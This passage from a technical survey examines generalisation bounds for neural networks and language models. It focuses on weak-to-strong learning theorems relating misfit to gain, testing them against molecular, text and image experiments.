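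Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, which they trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as the training set grew to about 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified all of them. Its boundary was accurate overall but bent the wrong way near each training point. They conjecture that deep networks generally combine a simple overall shape with small local irregularities. This remains a conjecture for language models, and the result does not cover training with explicit regularisation.

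### Whether any measure tracks the observed gap

A loose bound could still help in choosing between models if it ranked them correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They systematically varied common training settings to look for measures that might be causally related to generalisation, not merely correlated with it in a few models. Some measures surprisingly failed, while others looked promising.

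Average results made the promising measures look more reliable than they were. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) reports 1.6 million ranking comparisons for 24 measures derived from that study, on two image datasets. A comparison counts as an error if the measure and the generalisation error move in opposite directions. Every measure had at least one experimental setting in which all its comparisons were errors. A measure that is always right in nine settings and always wrong in the tenth has an average success rate of 90%, but someone working in the tenth setting would do better to reverse its rankings.

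The failures were more common in some cases than in others. On one dataset of house-number photographs, some measures were fairly dependable in 90% of the settings. *Position* (2025), which examines measures across three network architectures and two image datasets, argues that many are fragile. None of these comparisons involved fine-tuned language models, so they are a reason for caution about rankings of strong students but not direct evidence against those rankings.

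Bounds computed from the training data alone also have limits in principle, which are the subject of *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023). For example, suppose that a task has a million equally likely inputs and that a coin flip determined the correct label of each. Two algorithms see the labels of 1,000 inputs. The first memorises these and assigns the remaining labels by its own coin flips, so its error on new inputs is about 50%. The second has all the correct labels built in and makes no errors.

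Someone who sees only the training data and the finished classifier cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both the classifier is a table of coin flips that agrees with the training labels. No formula based only on the data and the classifier can be close to the true error in both cases, and one that is a valid bound for the first must be very loose for the second. A tight bound therefore needs further information, such as what the algorithm had built in before it saw the labels, which is a great deal for a pretrained language model.

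### Bounds that count bits

Compression bounds make use of such information. Before looking at the data, the researcher assigns every possible model $h$ a probability $P(h)$, with a total of at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/P(h)) + \log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $R(h)$ and $\hat R(h)$ are again the errors on new data and on the $m$ training examples. The proof divides the permitted chance of failure, $\delta$, among the models in proportion to their probabilities. A model with a large share gets a tight bound and a model with a tiny share gets a loose one, so the flexible models in the class no longer spoil the guarantee for the simple ones.

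A common choice is to give a model that takes $C$ bits to write down a probability of about $2^{-C}$, which makes $\log(1/P(h))$ about $0.69\,C$. With 100,000 examples, the square root is 0.1 for a description of roughly 2,900 bits and about 235 for a billion parameters stored at 16 bits each. A model that has memorised 100,000 random yes-or-no labels typically needs at least about 100,000 bits, because its description has to contain the labels in some form. Its error bound is then at least 0.59, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of guessing. Unlike measures that depend only on the architecture, description length can therefore distinguish a model that learned a pattern from one that memorised noise.

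PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea from single models to probability distributions over models. The penalty depends on how far the distribution after training is from the one chosen beforehand. Dziugaite and Roy used this approach in 2017 to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Their bounds apply to stochastic networks, whose weights vary at random, not to the ordinary trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression and added randomness may work because they suppress the part of the weights that records noise.

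Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, extended compression bounds to language models with over 800 million parameters. They used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, and generated the entries of those matrices from a much shorter list of trained numbers. The resulting bounds were better than random guessing for both the average loss and the share of next tokens (words or parts of words) that the model gets wrong. With LoRA alone, the bound on wrong tokens was vacuous. Larger models had better bounds, the opposite of what one would expect from counting parameters.

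These bounds require compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades its performance, according to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They need so much compression partly because they treat a whole document as one example, since the tokens within it depend on each other. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) instead counts each token as a data point, which makes $m$ far larger.

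Finzi and colleagues improved on that approach. Let $\mathcal C$ be the model's description length divided by the number of training tokens, and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Their limit on the increase in loss from training tokens to new ones is

$$\mathcal C\log V \;+\; \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C} \;+\; \sqrt{2\mathcal C} \;+\; \text{quantisation gap}$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and the quantisation gap is the drop in performance from storing each parameter with fewer bits. The $\sqrt{2\mathcal C}$ comes from mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, because a single confident mistake could otherwise have an unlimited loss.

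As a typical case, Finzi and colleagues take 20 training tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000. Then $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9, and the four terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in total (one nat is 1.44 bits). If the measured loss is about 2 nats, the bound is therefore about 3.8, while random guessing scores about 11. Earlier token-level bounds had a leading term proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal C}\log V$, which would be about three times as large as the first term here, before constants.

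The bound also improved with model size when evaluated on models from the open Pythia family, as the measured loss did. But it covers only new tokens that follow the contexts in the training data, not whole new documents. It also depends on having many more tokens than parameters, whereas fine-tuning a billion-parameter model on 100,000 labels involves 10,000 parameters per label.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss of already trained models by counting the internal features a model uses, which number in the tens of thousands, instead of its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss was 7.37 bits per token and the bound was 14.84, just under the 15.62 bits of random guessing. A non-vacuous bound can therefore guarantee very little. On a typical prediction, the model gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 165, but the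 bound guaranteed only about 1 in 29,000. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits and was vacuous.

The tightest of these results is for fine-tuning. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fine-tuned a pretrained model of 4 billion parameters on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The pretrained weights exist before the fine-tuning data are drawn, so only the update adds to the description length. Zhu and colleagues first trained a large update without limiting its size, then trained a very small one to imitate the result. The small update had 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound still holds because it depends only on the final model, not on how it was found.

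For mathematics, the update took 7,726 bits and the training set had 456,285 problems, so the square-root term is about 0.08. Across the four domains, after smaller penalties for sampling, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the model before fine-tuning. The small updates kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy of the large ones. Standard LoRA on the same model gave vacuous bounds, even in its smallest form.

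| Source and model | Measured | Bound | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finzi and colleagues, typical case | loss of about 2.9 bits | about 5.5 bits | about 15.6 bits |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, GPT-2 Small | loss of 7.37 bits | 14.84 bits | 15.62 bits |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension*, Gemma-2B | loss of 6.43 bits | 13.60 bits | 17.97 bits |
| Zhu and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | accuracy in four domains | 6 to 11 points lower | below the bound in every domain |

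An easier way to measure a model's accuracy is to test it on labelled examples that were not used in training. With 4,096 such examples, the uncertainty at 95% confidence is about 2 percentage points, whatever the model's size. A compression bound is more useful as an explanation. It shows that fine-tuning can succeed with an update of a few thousand bits, which is too few to memorise hundreds of thousands of answers.

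### The same bounds with weak labels

A strong student also starts from pretrained weights, so the relevant complexity is much lower than its parameter count suggests. If it trains only a final layer on 4,096 features, it adjusts 4,097 parameters. With 100,000 weak labels, √(parameters / examples) is about 0.2, compared with 100 for a billion parameters. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) reports valid and reasonably tight bounds for a classification layer trained this way on top of a language model to detect hate speech.

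Even low-rank updates can leave the bound vacuous. If a model has 250 weight matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, and each receives a LoRA update of rank 1, the smallest possible, there are about 2 million trained numbers and the term is about 4.5. Much stronger compression can still leave a large penalty on small datasets. An update of 7,726 bits would have a penalty of about 23 points with 50,000 examples, the number of puzzles in Burns and colleagues' chess experiment, and 73 points with 5,000. These calculations also assume that the pretrained weights do not depend on the fine-tuning examples, which is doubtful for public benchmarks that may have been part of the pretraining data.

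Even a perfectly tight bound of this kind would limit only the misfit. In the earlier example, a teacher error of 30% and a misfit of 10% limit the student's true error to 40%. A complexity penalty of 8 points would raise that limit to 48%. If the student agreed fully with the teacher, the limit would fall to 30%, the teacher's own error, and reducing complexity could not lower it further.

A preference for short descriptions does not favour the truth over the teacher's mistakes. Random errors take many bits to describe, so a simple student cannot copy them all. But if the weak teacher is a small pretrained model with a short update, its labels have a short description, errors included. Whether the student copies those errors depends on how easily its own features can express them, and neither its parameter count nor the number of bits in its update determines this.

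Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, prove a bound for weak-to-strong learning in which the role of complexity is explicit. For a family of losses that compare probability distributions, they show that with high probability

$$|\text{err(student)} - \text{err(teacher)}| \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\text{training misfit}}\right) + O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4} + O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

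where both errors are true errors, $n$ is the number of weakly labelled examples and $C$ now measures the complexity of the student's class. Halving the complexity term takes 16 times as many examples. The left-hand side is an absolute difference, so the bound limits improvement and deterioration alike. Lower complexity and more data do not push the student above its teacher. They only tighten the range around the teacher's error in which the student's error must lie. Yao and colleagues conclude that getting past this barrier takes additional assumptions, such as a convex set of student functions or normally distributed data.

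## The misfit bound for regression, tested on molecules

Yao and colleagues' bound allows the student to be better or worse than its teacher. Charikar and colleagues rule out a worse student by assuming that the functions available to the student form a convex set and that this set contains the true function. The teacher can be any function.

### A proof by projection

The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and trains a final layer on the weak labels. It has enough data to find the function in its set that is closest to the teacher in squared error. Theorem 1 then guarantees that

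$$\text{err(student)} \;\le\; \text{err(teacher)} - \text{misfit}$$

so the gain is at least as large as the misfit.

The proof treats functions as points in space, with the average squared difference between two functions as the squared distance between their points. Call the truth $g$, the teacher $T$ and the student $S$. Because $S$ is the point of the student's set nearest to $T$, it is the projection of $T$ onto that set. Going from $T$ to $g$ by way of $S$ and expanding the square gives

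$$\lVert g-T\rVert^2 = \lVert g-S\rVert^2 + \lVert S-T\rVert^2 + 2\langle g-S,\; S-T\rangle$$

From left to right, these terms are the teacher's error, the student's error, the misfit and a cross-term. The brackets in the cross-term again stand for an average product. The theorem follows if the cross-term is not negative.

Realisability puts $g$ in the student's set, and convexity then puts every point on the straight line from $S$ to $g$ in the set too. None of those points can be nearer to $T$ than $S$ is. But moving a fraction $t$ of the way from $S$ to $g$ changes the squared distance to $T$ by

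$$2t\,\langle g-S,\; S-T\rangle + t^2\,\lVert g-S\rVert^2$$

When $t$ is tiny, $t^2$ is far smaller, so a negative cross-term would make the change negative, and $S$ would not be the nearest point. The cross-term therefore cannot be negative. Geometrically, the triangle's angle at $S$ is at least 90 degrees, and the theorem is Pythagoras's with an inequality in place of the equality.

For a linear final layer, the inequality becomes an equality. The student's functions then form a flat space without edges, so the student can move from $S$ directly away from $g$ as well as towards it. The same argument then shows that the cross-term cannot be positive either, so it is zero. The gain can exceed the misfit only if the set of functions has an edge, for example because the size of the weights is capped.

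Without convexity, the result can fail badly. Suppose the student can output only the constant 0 or the constant 3, the truth is 0, and the teacher always outputs 1.6. Fitting the student to the teacher gives 3, because 3 is nearer to 1.6 than 0 is. The student's squared error is then 9, compared with the teacher's 2.56.

### What realisability contributes

A two-coordinate example shows how much the misfit bound depends on realisability. Each function is a pair of numbers, and the squared distance between two functions is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The student can use only the first coordinate, so its second is always 0. The teacher is (1.3, 0.5), and the student's best imitation of it is (1.3, 0).

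| | Target (1, 0) | Target (1, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Student's error | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Misfit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gain | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Teacher's error minus misfit | 0.09 | −0.15 |

In both cases the student drops the teacher's second coordinate and the misfit is the same, as in Li and Cai's coin-flip example. With the first target, which the student can represent, the whole 0.5 was an error, so dropping it helps. With the second, 0.4 of the 0.5 was correct, so dropping it hurts.

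For a linear student, the teacher's error splits into a part that the student can express, and so copies, and a part that it filters out. Li and Cai work out the two extremes. If the student copies the whole error, its own error is the teacher's plus the ceiling's, and if it filters out the whole error, its own error is just the ceiling's. In general,

$$\text{gain} = \text{filtered part of the teacher's error} - \text{ceiling's error}$$

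With the second target, the filtered part is $0.1^2 = 0.01$ and the ceiling's error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$, so the gain is $0.01 - 0.16 = -0.15$. Under realisability, the ceiling's error is zero and the filtered part equals the misfit, so the formula reduces to the theorem.

The ceiling is worse than the teacher here, but this does not cause the loss. A teacher at (1.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.26, well above the ceiling's, and the gain is still −0.15.

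When the misfit is larger than the teacher's error, as in the last row of the table, the theorem's upper bound on the student's error is negative. A true error cannot be negative, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false.

### Imperfect representations and limited data

Theorem 2 is the version with error terms given earlier, which relaxes realisability and allows for a finite number of weak labels. Let $\varepsilon$ again be the true error of the best function in the student's set, and $a$ the squared distance between that function and the student. With unlimited data, the proof gives

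$$\text{err(student)} \le \text{err(teacher)} - \text{misfit} + 2\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\text{err(teacher)}} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon a}$$

The theorem abbreviates the last three terms to $O(\sqrt\varepsilon)$, but they are large even for a good representation. If the teacher's error is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the first two already add 0.22 to the bound, so it cannot guarantee any improvement when the misfit is below 0.22. In the second column of the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.16 and $a$ is 0.09, and the three terms add up to 0.81. The bound is then 0.66, which holds because the student's error is 0.25, but it is far above the teacher's error of 0.10.

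The other two terms, of order $(C/n)^{1/4}$ and $(\log(1/\delta)/n)^{1/4}$, account for the finite sample, where $C$ is again the complexity of the student's set. The fourth root comes from taking a square root twice. By uniform convergence, the trained student's misfit is within about $\sqrt{C/n}$ of the smallest possible. By the projection argument, the squared distance between the trained student and the ideal one is also at most about $\sqrt{C/n}$. The second square root turns this into a bound on the unsquared distance, which the triangle inequality needs to bound the difference in error.

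The largest of the molecular datasets that Charikar and colleagues used is Lipop, in which the task is to predict how a compound divides itself between octanol, an oily alcohol, and water. According to Wu, Ramsundar and colleagues (2017), in *MoleculeNet*, the benchmark collection it belongs to, it has 4,200 compounds. They put 80% of each dataset into training, which here is 3,360 compounds. The student trains a linear layer on 768 features, and taking $C$ to be 768 gives

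$$\left(\frac{768}{3360}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.69$$

If half of those compounds went to training the teacher, the term would be 0.82. The squared errors on Lipop are only a little above 1, so this term alone would exceed most gains. Halving it from 0.69 would take about 54,000 compounds, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 7.7 million. The theorem does not specify the constant in front of the term, so 0.69 indicates a scale and is not a computed bound.

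### Synthetic tests and reversed roles

In the synthetic experiments, a random network with five hidden layers turned eight input numbers into 16 features, and every task was a linear function of those features. Charikar and colleagues pretrained a two-layer network as the weak model and an eight-layer network as the strong one, each on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples per task. They then froze both representations and drew 100 new tasks. For each new task, they trained the weak model's final layer on 2,000 examples with true labels, then trained the strong model's final layer on 2,000 new examples labelled by the weak model.

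They ran three versions. In the first, the student used the true representation, so realisability held exactly. In the second, both models used their pretrained representations. In the third, each model used a copy of the true representation with random noise added to its weights, five times as much for the teacher as for the student. The gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit in all three.

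The first version is a weak test of the theory. Equality is mathematically guaranteed for a linear student with a perfect representation, so a discrepancy could only have meant that training had not converged or that 2,000 examples were too few for 16 weights. The other two versions are more informative because they show that the relation can still hold when the representation is imperfect. But their representations were close to the truth by design, because the student was either pretrained on tasks from the same family as the test tasks or started from the true weights.

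Charikar and colleagues also tested whether convexity is needed by applying a non-linear function to the output of the final layer. This made the student's set of functions non-convex, but the gain still matched the misfit for all three non-linear functions they tried, so the requirement may be stricter than necessary. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) assumes neither convexity nor realisability, but adds an extra term to the bound. It recovers Theorem 1 for convex classes.

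When the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one instead, the plots became mirror images, with the gain about equal to *minus* the misfit. This follows from the algebra for an almost perfect teacher, since everything the student fails to copy is correct. A misfit of a given size can therefore accompany an improvement or an equally large deterioration, depending on which model has the better representation.

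The larger model does not always have the better representation. In another run, the two-layer network was again the teacher, but pretraining used only 1,250 examples (5 tasks with 250 each) instead of 20,000. The plot looked like those from the runs with the roles reversed. With so little data, the simpler network had learned the better representation, and the larger student lost accuracy by imitating it imperfectly. Charikar and colleagues conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of the representation and not to expressive power. This is sensible, but it makes the theorem harder to apply, because the user has to know in advance that the student's representation is good enough for the task.

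### Predicting the properties of molecules

The strong model in the molecular experiments was MolBERT, which Fabian, Edlich and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Molecular representation learning with language models and domain-relevant auxiliary tasks*. It is a language model with about 85 million parameters that reads molecules as strings of characters. It was pretrained on about 1.6 million compounds, with tasks that included filling in hidden characters and predicting 200 chemical properties that software can calculate. The teachers had the same kind of architecture, but with 2 layers instead of 12 and 8 to 96 features instead of 768. They were pretrained for 2 passes over the data instead of 100.

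Besides Lipop, Charikar and colleagues used ESOL, which has the water solubility of 1,128 compounds, and FreeSolv, which has the energy released or absorbed when each of 642 small molecules dissolves in water. They ran every teacher on three different splits of each dataset and report that the misfit accurately characterises the gain. Their averages for Lipop are:

| Teacher's features | Teacher's error minus misfit | Student's true error | Difference |
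|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 0.09 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 0.04 |

If Theorem 1 applied, the second column would be an upper limit on the third. Instead, the second column is lower than the third in all eight rows, and in all 16 rows of the corresponding tables for ESOL and FreeSolv. The theorem's assumptions do not hold for these students, so these results do not refute it, but "teacher's error minus misfit" is not a valid bound here. No measured error could contradict Theorem 2, because its constants are unspecified.

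A rough calculation shows that the bound in Theorem 2 is loose. Fabian and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard non-linear method, on MolBERT's features with Lipop's true labels. Its root-mean-square error was 0.602, or 0.36 when squared. If the best linear layer has about the same error, and both papers use the same units, then $\varepsilon$ is about 0.36. The first two terms in $\varepsilon$ then add at least 1.8 for the best teacher, which puts the bound above 2.7 before any allowance for the finite sample. The student's measured squared error is 1.07. This is still far from good performance, as it is about three times the squared error of the support vector machine trained on the same features with true labels.

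The misfit predicts the size of the gain well on Lipop but poorly on ESOL and FreeSolv. The last column of the table shows how much the misfit exceeds the gain, which is 3% to 16% of the student's error on Lipop. On ESOL the excess ranges from 1.1 to 3.4, or 70% to 164% of the student's error. In four of the eight ESOL rows and one FreeSolv row, the teacher's error minus the misfit is negative, which is the warning sign from the two-coordinate example. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as evidence that the error terms of Theorem 2 are not negligible.

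| | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 4,200 | 1,128 | 642 |
| Training compounds at 80% | 3,360 | 902 | 514 |
| $(768/n)^{1/4}$ | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.11 |
| Misfit minus gain | 0.04 to 0.17 | 1.1 to 3.4 | 0.1 to 6.5 |
| The same as a share of the student's error | 3% to 16% | 70% to 164% | 1% to 103% |

Either relaxed assumption could be responsible. If realisability fails, the misfit exceeds the gain because some of what the student discards is true. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) identifies this as a significant reason for a similar excess in the classification version of the theorem, which uses cross-entropy.

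A shortage of data has the same effect. In the example with target (1, 0), if a small sample makes the student's first coordinate 1.1 or 1.5, equally often, instead of 1.3, the misfit rises from 0.25 to 0.29 because the student is no longer at the nearest point to the teacher. The average gain falls from 0.25 to 0.21. Sampling noise therefore increases the misfit and reduces the gain by the same amount. FreeSolv has fewer training compounds than the student has weights, and ESOL has only slightly more, so much of the misfit on these two datasets may be sampling noise. The pattern in the table fits that explanation, but three datasets with different units and tasks cannot confirm it.

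The sign of the gain is harder to judge from these runs. Theorem 1 predicts an improvement whenever the misfit is nonzero, so it cannot identify pairs in which the student will do worse than its teacher. Only the synthetic experiments with reversed roles were designed to produce such pairs, and in those the misfit did not indicate that the student would do worse.

Charikar and colleagues found largely the same trend in two text-based regression tasks. In one, a BERT model with 110 million parameters learned from smaller BERT models to grade English learners' essays on six criteria. In the other, a French model with 335 million parameters learned to score reviews of public services. They plot gain against misfit for both tasks but do not report the numbers needed for the comparison above.

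### Choosing among teachers

Charikar and colleagues also used these runs to test their rule of choosing the teacher with the smallest error minus misfit. The rule subtracts misfit because, for a linear student under realisability, this removes exactly the part of the teacher's error that the student would filter out. A teacher at (1.3, 5) with the target (1, 0) has an error of 25.09, but its student's error is still 0.09. Choosing by accuracy would rule out this teacher because of errors that don't carry over to its student.

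On Lipop the rule picks the best student, and the rank correlation between the rule's order and the true one is 0.93. That figure is less precise than it sounds, because the five students in the middle of the true order have errors between 1.12 and 1.19, and several differ by less than the variation between splits. On ESOL the rule also picks the best student, but the correlation is 0.64. On FreeSolv the correlation is 0.57, and the rule picks a student with an error of 5.0 when the best has 3.8. With only eight teachers, a rank correlation below about 0.74 is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

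A much simpler rule is to prefer the teacher with the most features, which requires no training and no labels:

| Rank correlation with the student's true error | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error minus misfit | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Number of features in the teacher | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The simple rule ranks the students better on two of the three datasets. It picks the same student as the misfit rule on Lipop and ESOL, and a slightly better one on FreeSolv. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the misfit improves the choice. It also doesn't show that width is a good guide in general, because these teachers differed in little else. The most natural test would compare the misfit rule with choosing by the teacher's error alone, but the published tables report only the difference between that error and the misfit.

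The rule also has limited practical use, because anyone who has the true labels needed to compute the teacher's error can use them to measure each student's error directly. It saves work only when the teacher's error is already known from earlier tests and the labels are no longer available.

Charikar and colleagues also suggest that combining several teachers could give a gain close to the sum of their misfits. Plain averaging cannot achieve this for a linear student, because the misfit of an averaged teacher is never more than the average of the separate misfits. Li and Cai point out that a student can also improve on a combination of teachers and still be worse than the best of them. If the target is (1, 0), for example, a perfect teacher and one at (2, 2) average to (1.5, 1), which has an error of 1.25. The student reduces this to 0.25, but the perfect teacher's error is 0.

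## The misfit bound for classification, tested on text and images

Charikar and colleagues' theorem concerns squared error, but most weak-to-strong experiments involve classification, and researchers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy. Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove that the gain in cross-entropy is also at least as large as the misfit, up to an error term. Unusually, their result requires the training loss to swap the roles of teacher and student, and the student to average many final layers.

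### Disagreement between probabilities

Squared distance is one of a family of measures called Bregman divergences. Each of them starts from a strictly convex function $\psi$, whose graph curves upwards everywhere. The divergence between $x$ and $y$ is the height of the graph at $x$ above the tangent drawn at $y$:

$$D(x,y) = \psi(x) - \psi(y) - \psi'(y)\,(x-y)$$

With $\psi(x) = x^2$, this is $(x-y)^2$. With $\psi(p) = p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "yes", it is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence:

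$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

KL divergence is zero only if the two probabilities are equal, and swapping them can change its value. For example, $\text{KL}(0.7\,\|\,0.99)$ is 0.78 nats, but $\text{KL}(0.99\,\|\,0.7)$ is only 0.31. A model's cross-entropy against the truth is KL(truth ‖ model) plus a term that depends only on the truth. That term is the same for teacher and student, so it cancels out of the gain.

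Pythagoras's inequality holds for every Bregman divergence. Suppose a convex set contains the truth $g$, and $S$ is the member of the set with the smallest $D(S,T)$ for a teacher $T$. Then $D(g,T) \ge D(g,S) + D(S,T)$. For KL divergence this gives

$$\text{err(student)} \;\le\; \text{err(teacher)} - \text{KL(student}\,\|\,\text{teacher)}$$

where both errors are cross-entropies against the truth. As in the squared-error theorem, the teacher can be any model. Yao and colleagues proved the same inequality independently in their paper on the swapped loss.

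An exact identity from that paper helps to explain the result. Adding up over the possible answers $i$ and averaging over inputs,

$$\text{gain} = \Big\langle \sum_i g_i \log\frac{S_i}{T_i} \Big\rangle, \qquad \text{misfit} = \Big\langle \sum_i S_i \log\frac{S_i}{T_i} \Big\rangle$$

The two formulas differ only in the probabilities that weight the logarithms, so the gain would equal the misfit if the student's probabilities were correct. Gain minus misfit is the rate at which the misfit changes as the student starts to move from $S$ towards $g$. As in the squared-error proof, this rate cannot be negative at the closest member of the set.

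This argument works only if training minimises KL(student ‖ teacher). Standard cross-entropy training minimises KL(teacher ‖ student) instead. Suppose inputs A and B are equally common, and the student must give both the same probability of "yes". The teacher's probability is 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B. Standard training averages these probabilities, so the student outputs 0.7. Minimising KL(student ‖ teacher) averages the log-odds. The teacher's odds are 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the student's are 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

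| | Swapped loss | Standard loss |
|---|---|---|
| Misfit, as minimised in training | 0.112 | 0.102 |
| Gain if the truth is 0.5 on both inputs | 0.112 | 0.168 |
| Gain if the truth is 0.7 on both inputs | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gain if the truth is 0.9 on both inputs | 0.112 | 0.068 |

With the swapped loss, the gain equals the misfit for every true function that the student can represent. With the standard loss, the gain depends on the true function and can be smaller than the misfit, so the size of the misfit no longer determines the size of the gain. Under the same assumptions, the gain still cannot be negative, by Jensen's inequality.

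### Why the student needs many final layers

The final layer, or head, converts a weighted sum of the student's features into a probability with an S-shaped function. Such heads do not form a convex set. For example, if one head rises from 0 to 1 around $x=-5$ and another around $x=5$, their average levels off at 0.5 between the two, which no single head can reproduce.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train $k$ heads together and use a weighted average of their probabilities. Representing every possible mixture exactly could take one more head than there are distinct inputs, which is impractical. They prove that $k$ heads leave an error of order $\sqrt{c/k}$, where $c$ is the number of classes. In the proof, they draw $k$ heads at random from an ideal mixture, in proportion to their weights. The average of the draws approximates the whole mixture, and the accuracy of this approximation hardly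 depends on how many heads the mixture contains.

With 100 heads, $\sqrt{c/k}$ is 0.14 for two classes, 0.32 for ten and 3.2 for 1,000. Making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many heads. The theorem does not specify the constant in front, so these numbers show only how the error scales.

The theorem also requires regularisation that keeps the heads' probabilities away from 0 and 1. This conflicts with realisability on tasks with definite answers, such as science questions, because the correct answer has a true probability of 1, which no regularised head can output. Realisability can therefore hold only approximately on most benchmarks, however good the representation is.

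Standard training with a single head also has a matching guarantee, because linear heads form a convex set when their outputs are log-odds. But that guarantee applies to the reversed error, KL(model ‖ truth), which is infinite whenever a model gives any probability to an answer that is certainly wrong.

### Results on text and images

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first adapted Charikar and colleagues' synthetic design to classification with 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. With 100 heads, the gain was almost equal to the misfit, though the points scattered more with 100 classes.

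The language experiments used the smallest GPT-2 model as the teacher and GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL as students. The four datasets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), SciQ, CosmosQA (common-sense reading comprehension) and Amazon Polarity (the sentiment of product reviews). The teacher's head trained on half of each training set with true labels, then labelled the other half for the students. Each student again had 100 heads on a fixed representation, and the results are averages over 10 random initialisations.

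Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. On all four datasets, larger students had a larger misfit and a lower test loss. Accuracy never fell with student size on any dataset except BoolQ, though the theorem does not cover accuracy. Accuracies were lower than in Burns and colleagues' experiments, where the whole student could adapt. Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out a fifth dataset, of human preferences between chatbot responses, because earlier results on it were so noisy that no model seemed to beat guessing. Recovery has been lowest on this kind of task.

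In the image experiments, AlexNet was the teacher for two newer models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. On both datasets, the student with the larger misfit had the lower loss and the higher accuracy. On ImageNet, ViT-B/8 also beat the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues reported for the same teacher and student. The new experiment used both the swapped loss and 100 heads, so this comparison cannot separate their effects.

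Mulgund and Pabbaraju then tested $k$ values of 1, 10, 50 and 100 for the largest students. More heads brought misfit and gain closer together on every dataset except ImageNet, but beyond a certain point adding heads helped little. They suspect that ImageNet differs because its 1,000 classes dominate the error term at these values of $k$.

However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, whereas the theorem without its error term requires the gain to be at least as large as the misfit. Ranking the students by misfit gave the right order, but the misfit overestimated how much they improved. This does not refute the theorem, because the theorem's assumptions do not hold exactly and its error term has an unspecified constant.

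### Measuring against the strong ceiling

Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute much of the excess misfit to a failure of realisability. When they trained the students on true labels to check this, a substantial test loss remained. They then measured the errors of teacher and student against the strong ceiling's predictions instead of the true labels. The student can represent the ceiling's function, so realisability then holds by construction. Across the language and image datasets, the gain measured this way was much closer to the misfit.

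This supports their diagnosis but changes the claim. The inequality holds with any model in the student's set in place of the truth, whether that is the ceiling model or one trained on deliberately wrong labels. Agreement between misfit and gain therefore shows that training came close to the best available imitation of the teacher, but not that the student moved closer to the correct answers.

The example with two inputs shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose the teacher is perfect, so its probabilities of 0.5 on A and 0.9 on B are the true ones. A ceiling that must give both inputs the same probability outputs 0.7, and the student trained with the swapped loss outputs 0.75. The student's gain is 0.112 when measured against the ceiling but −0.108 when measured against the truth. The second figure is negative because the student has replaced the teacher's correct probabilities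 with a single value for both inputs.

The real ceilings were better than this one, and the students did improve on the true labels. But the gain measured against the ceiling is a good substitute for the true gain only if the ceiling is right on the inputs where teacher and student differ, and we can't determine that from its average accuracy.

### Limits on improvement and calibration

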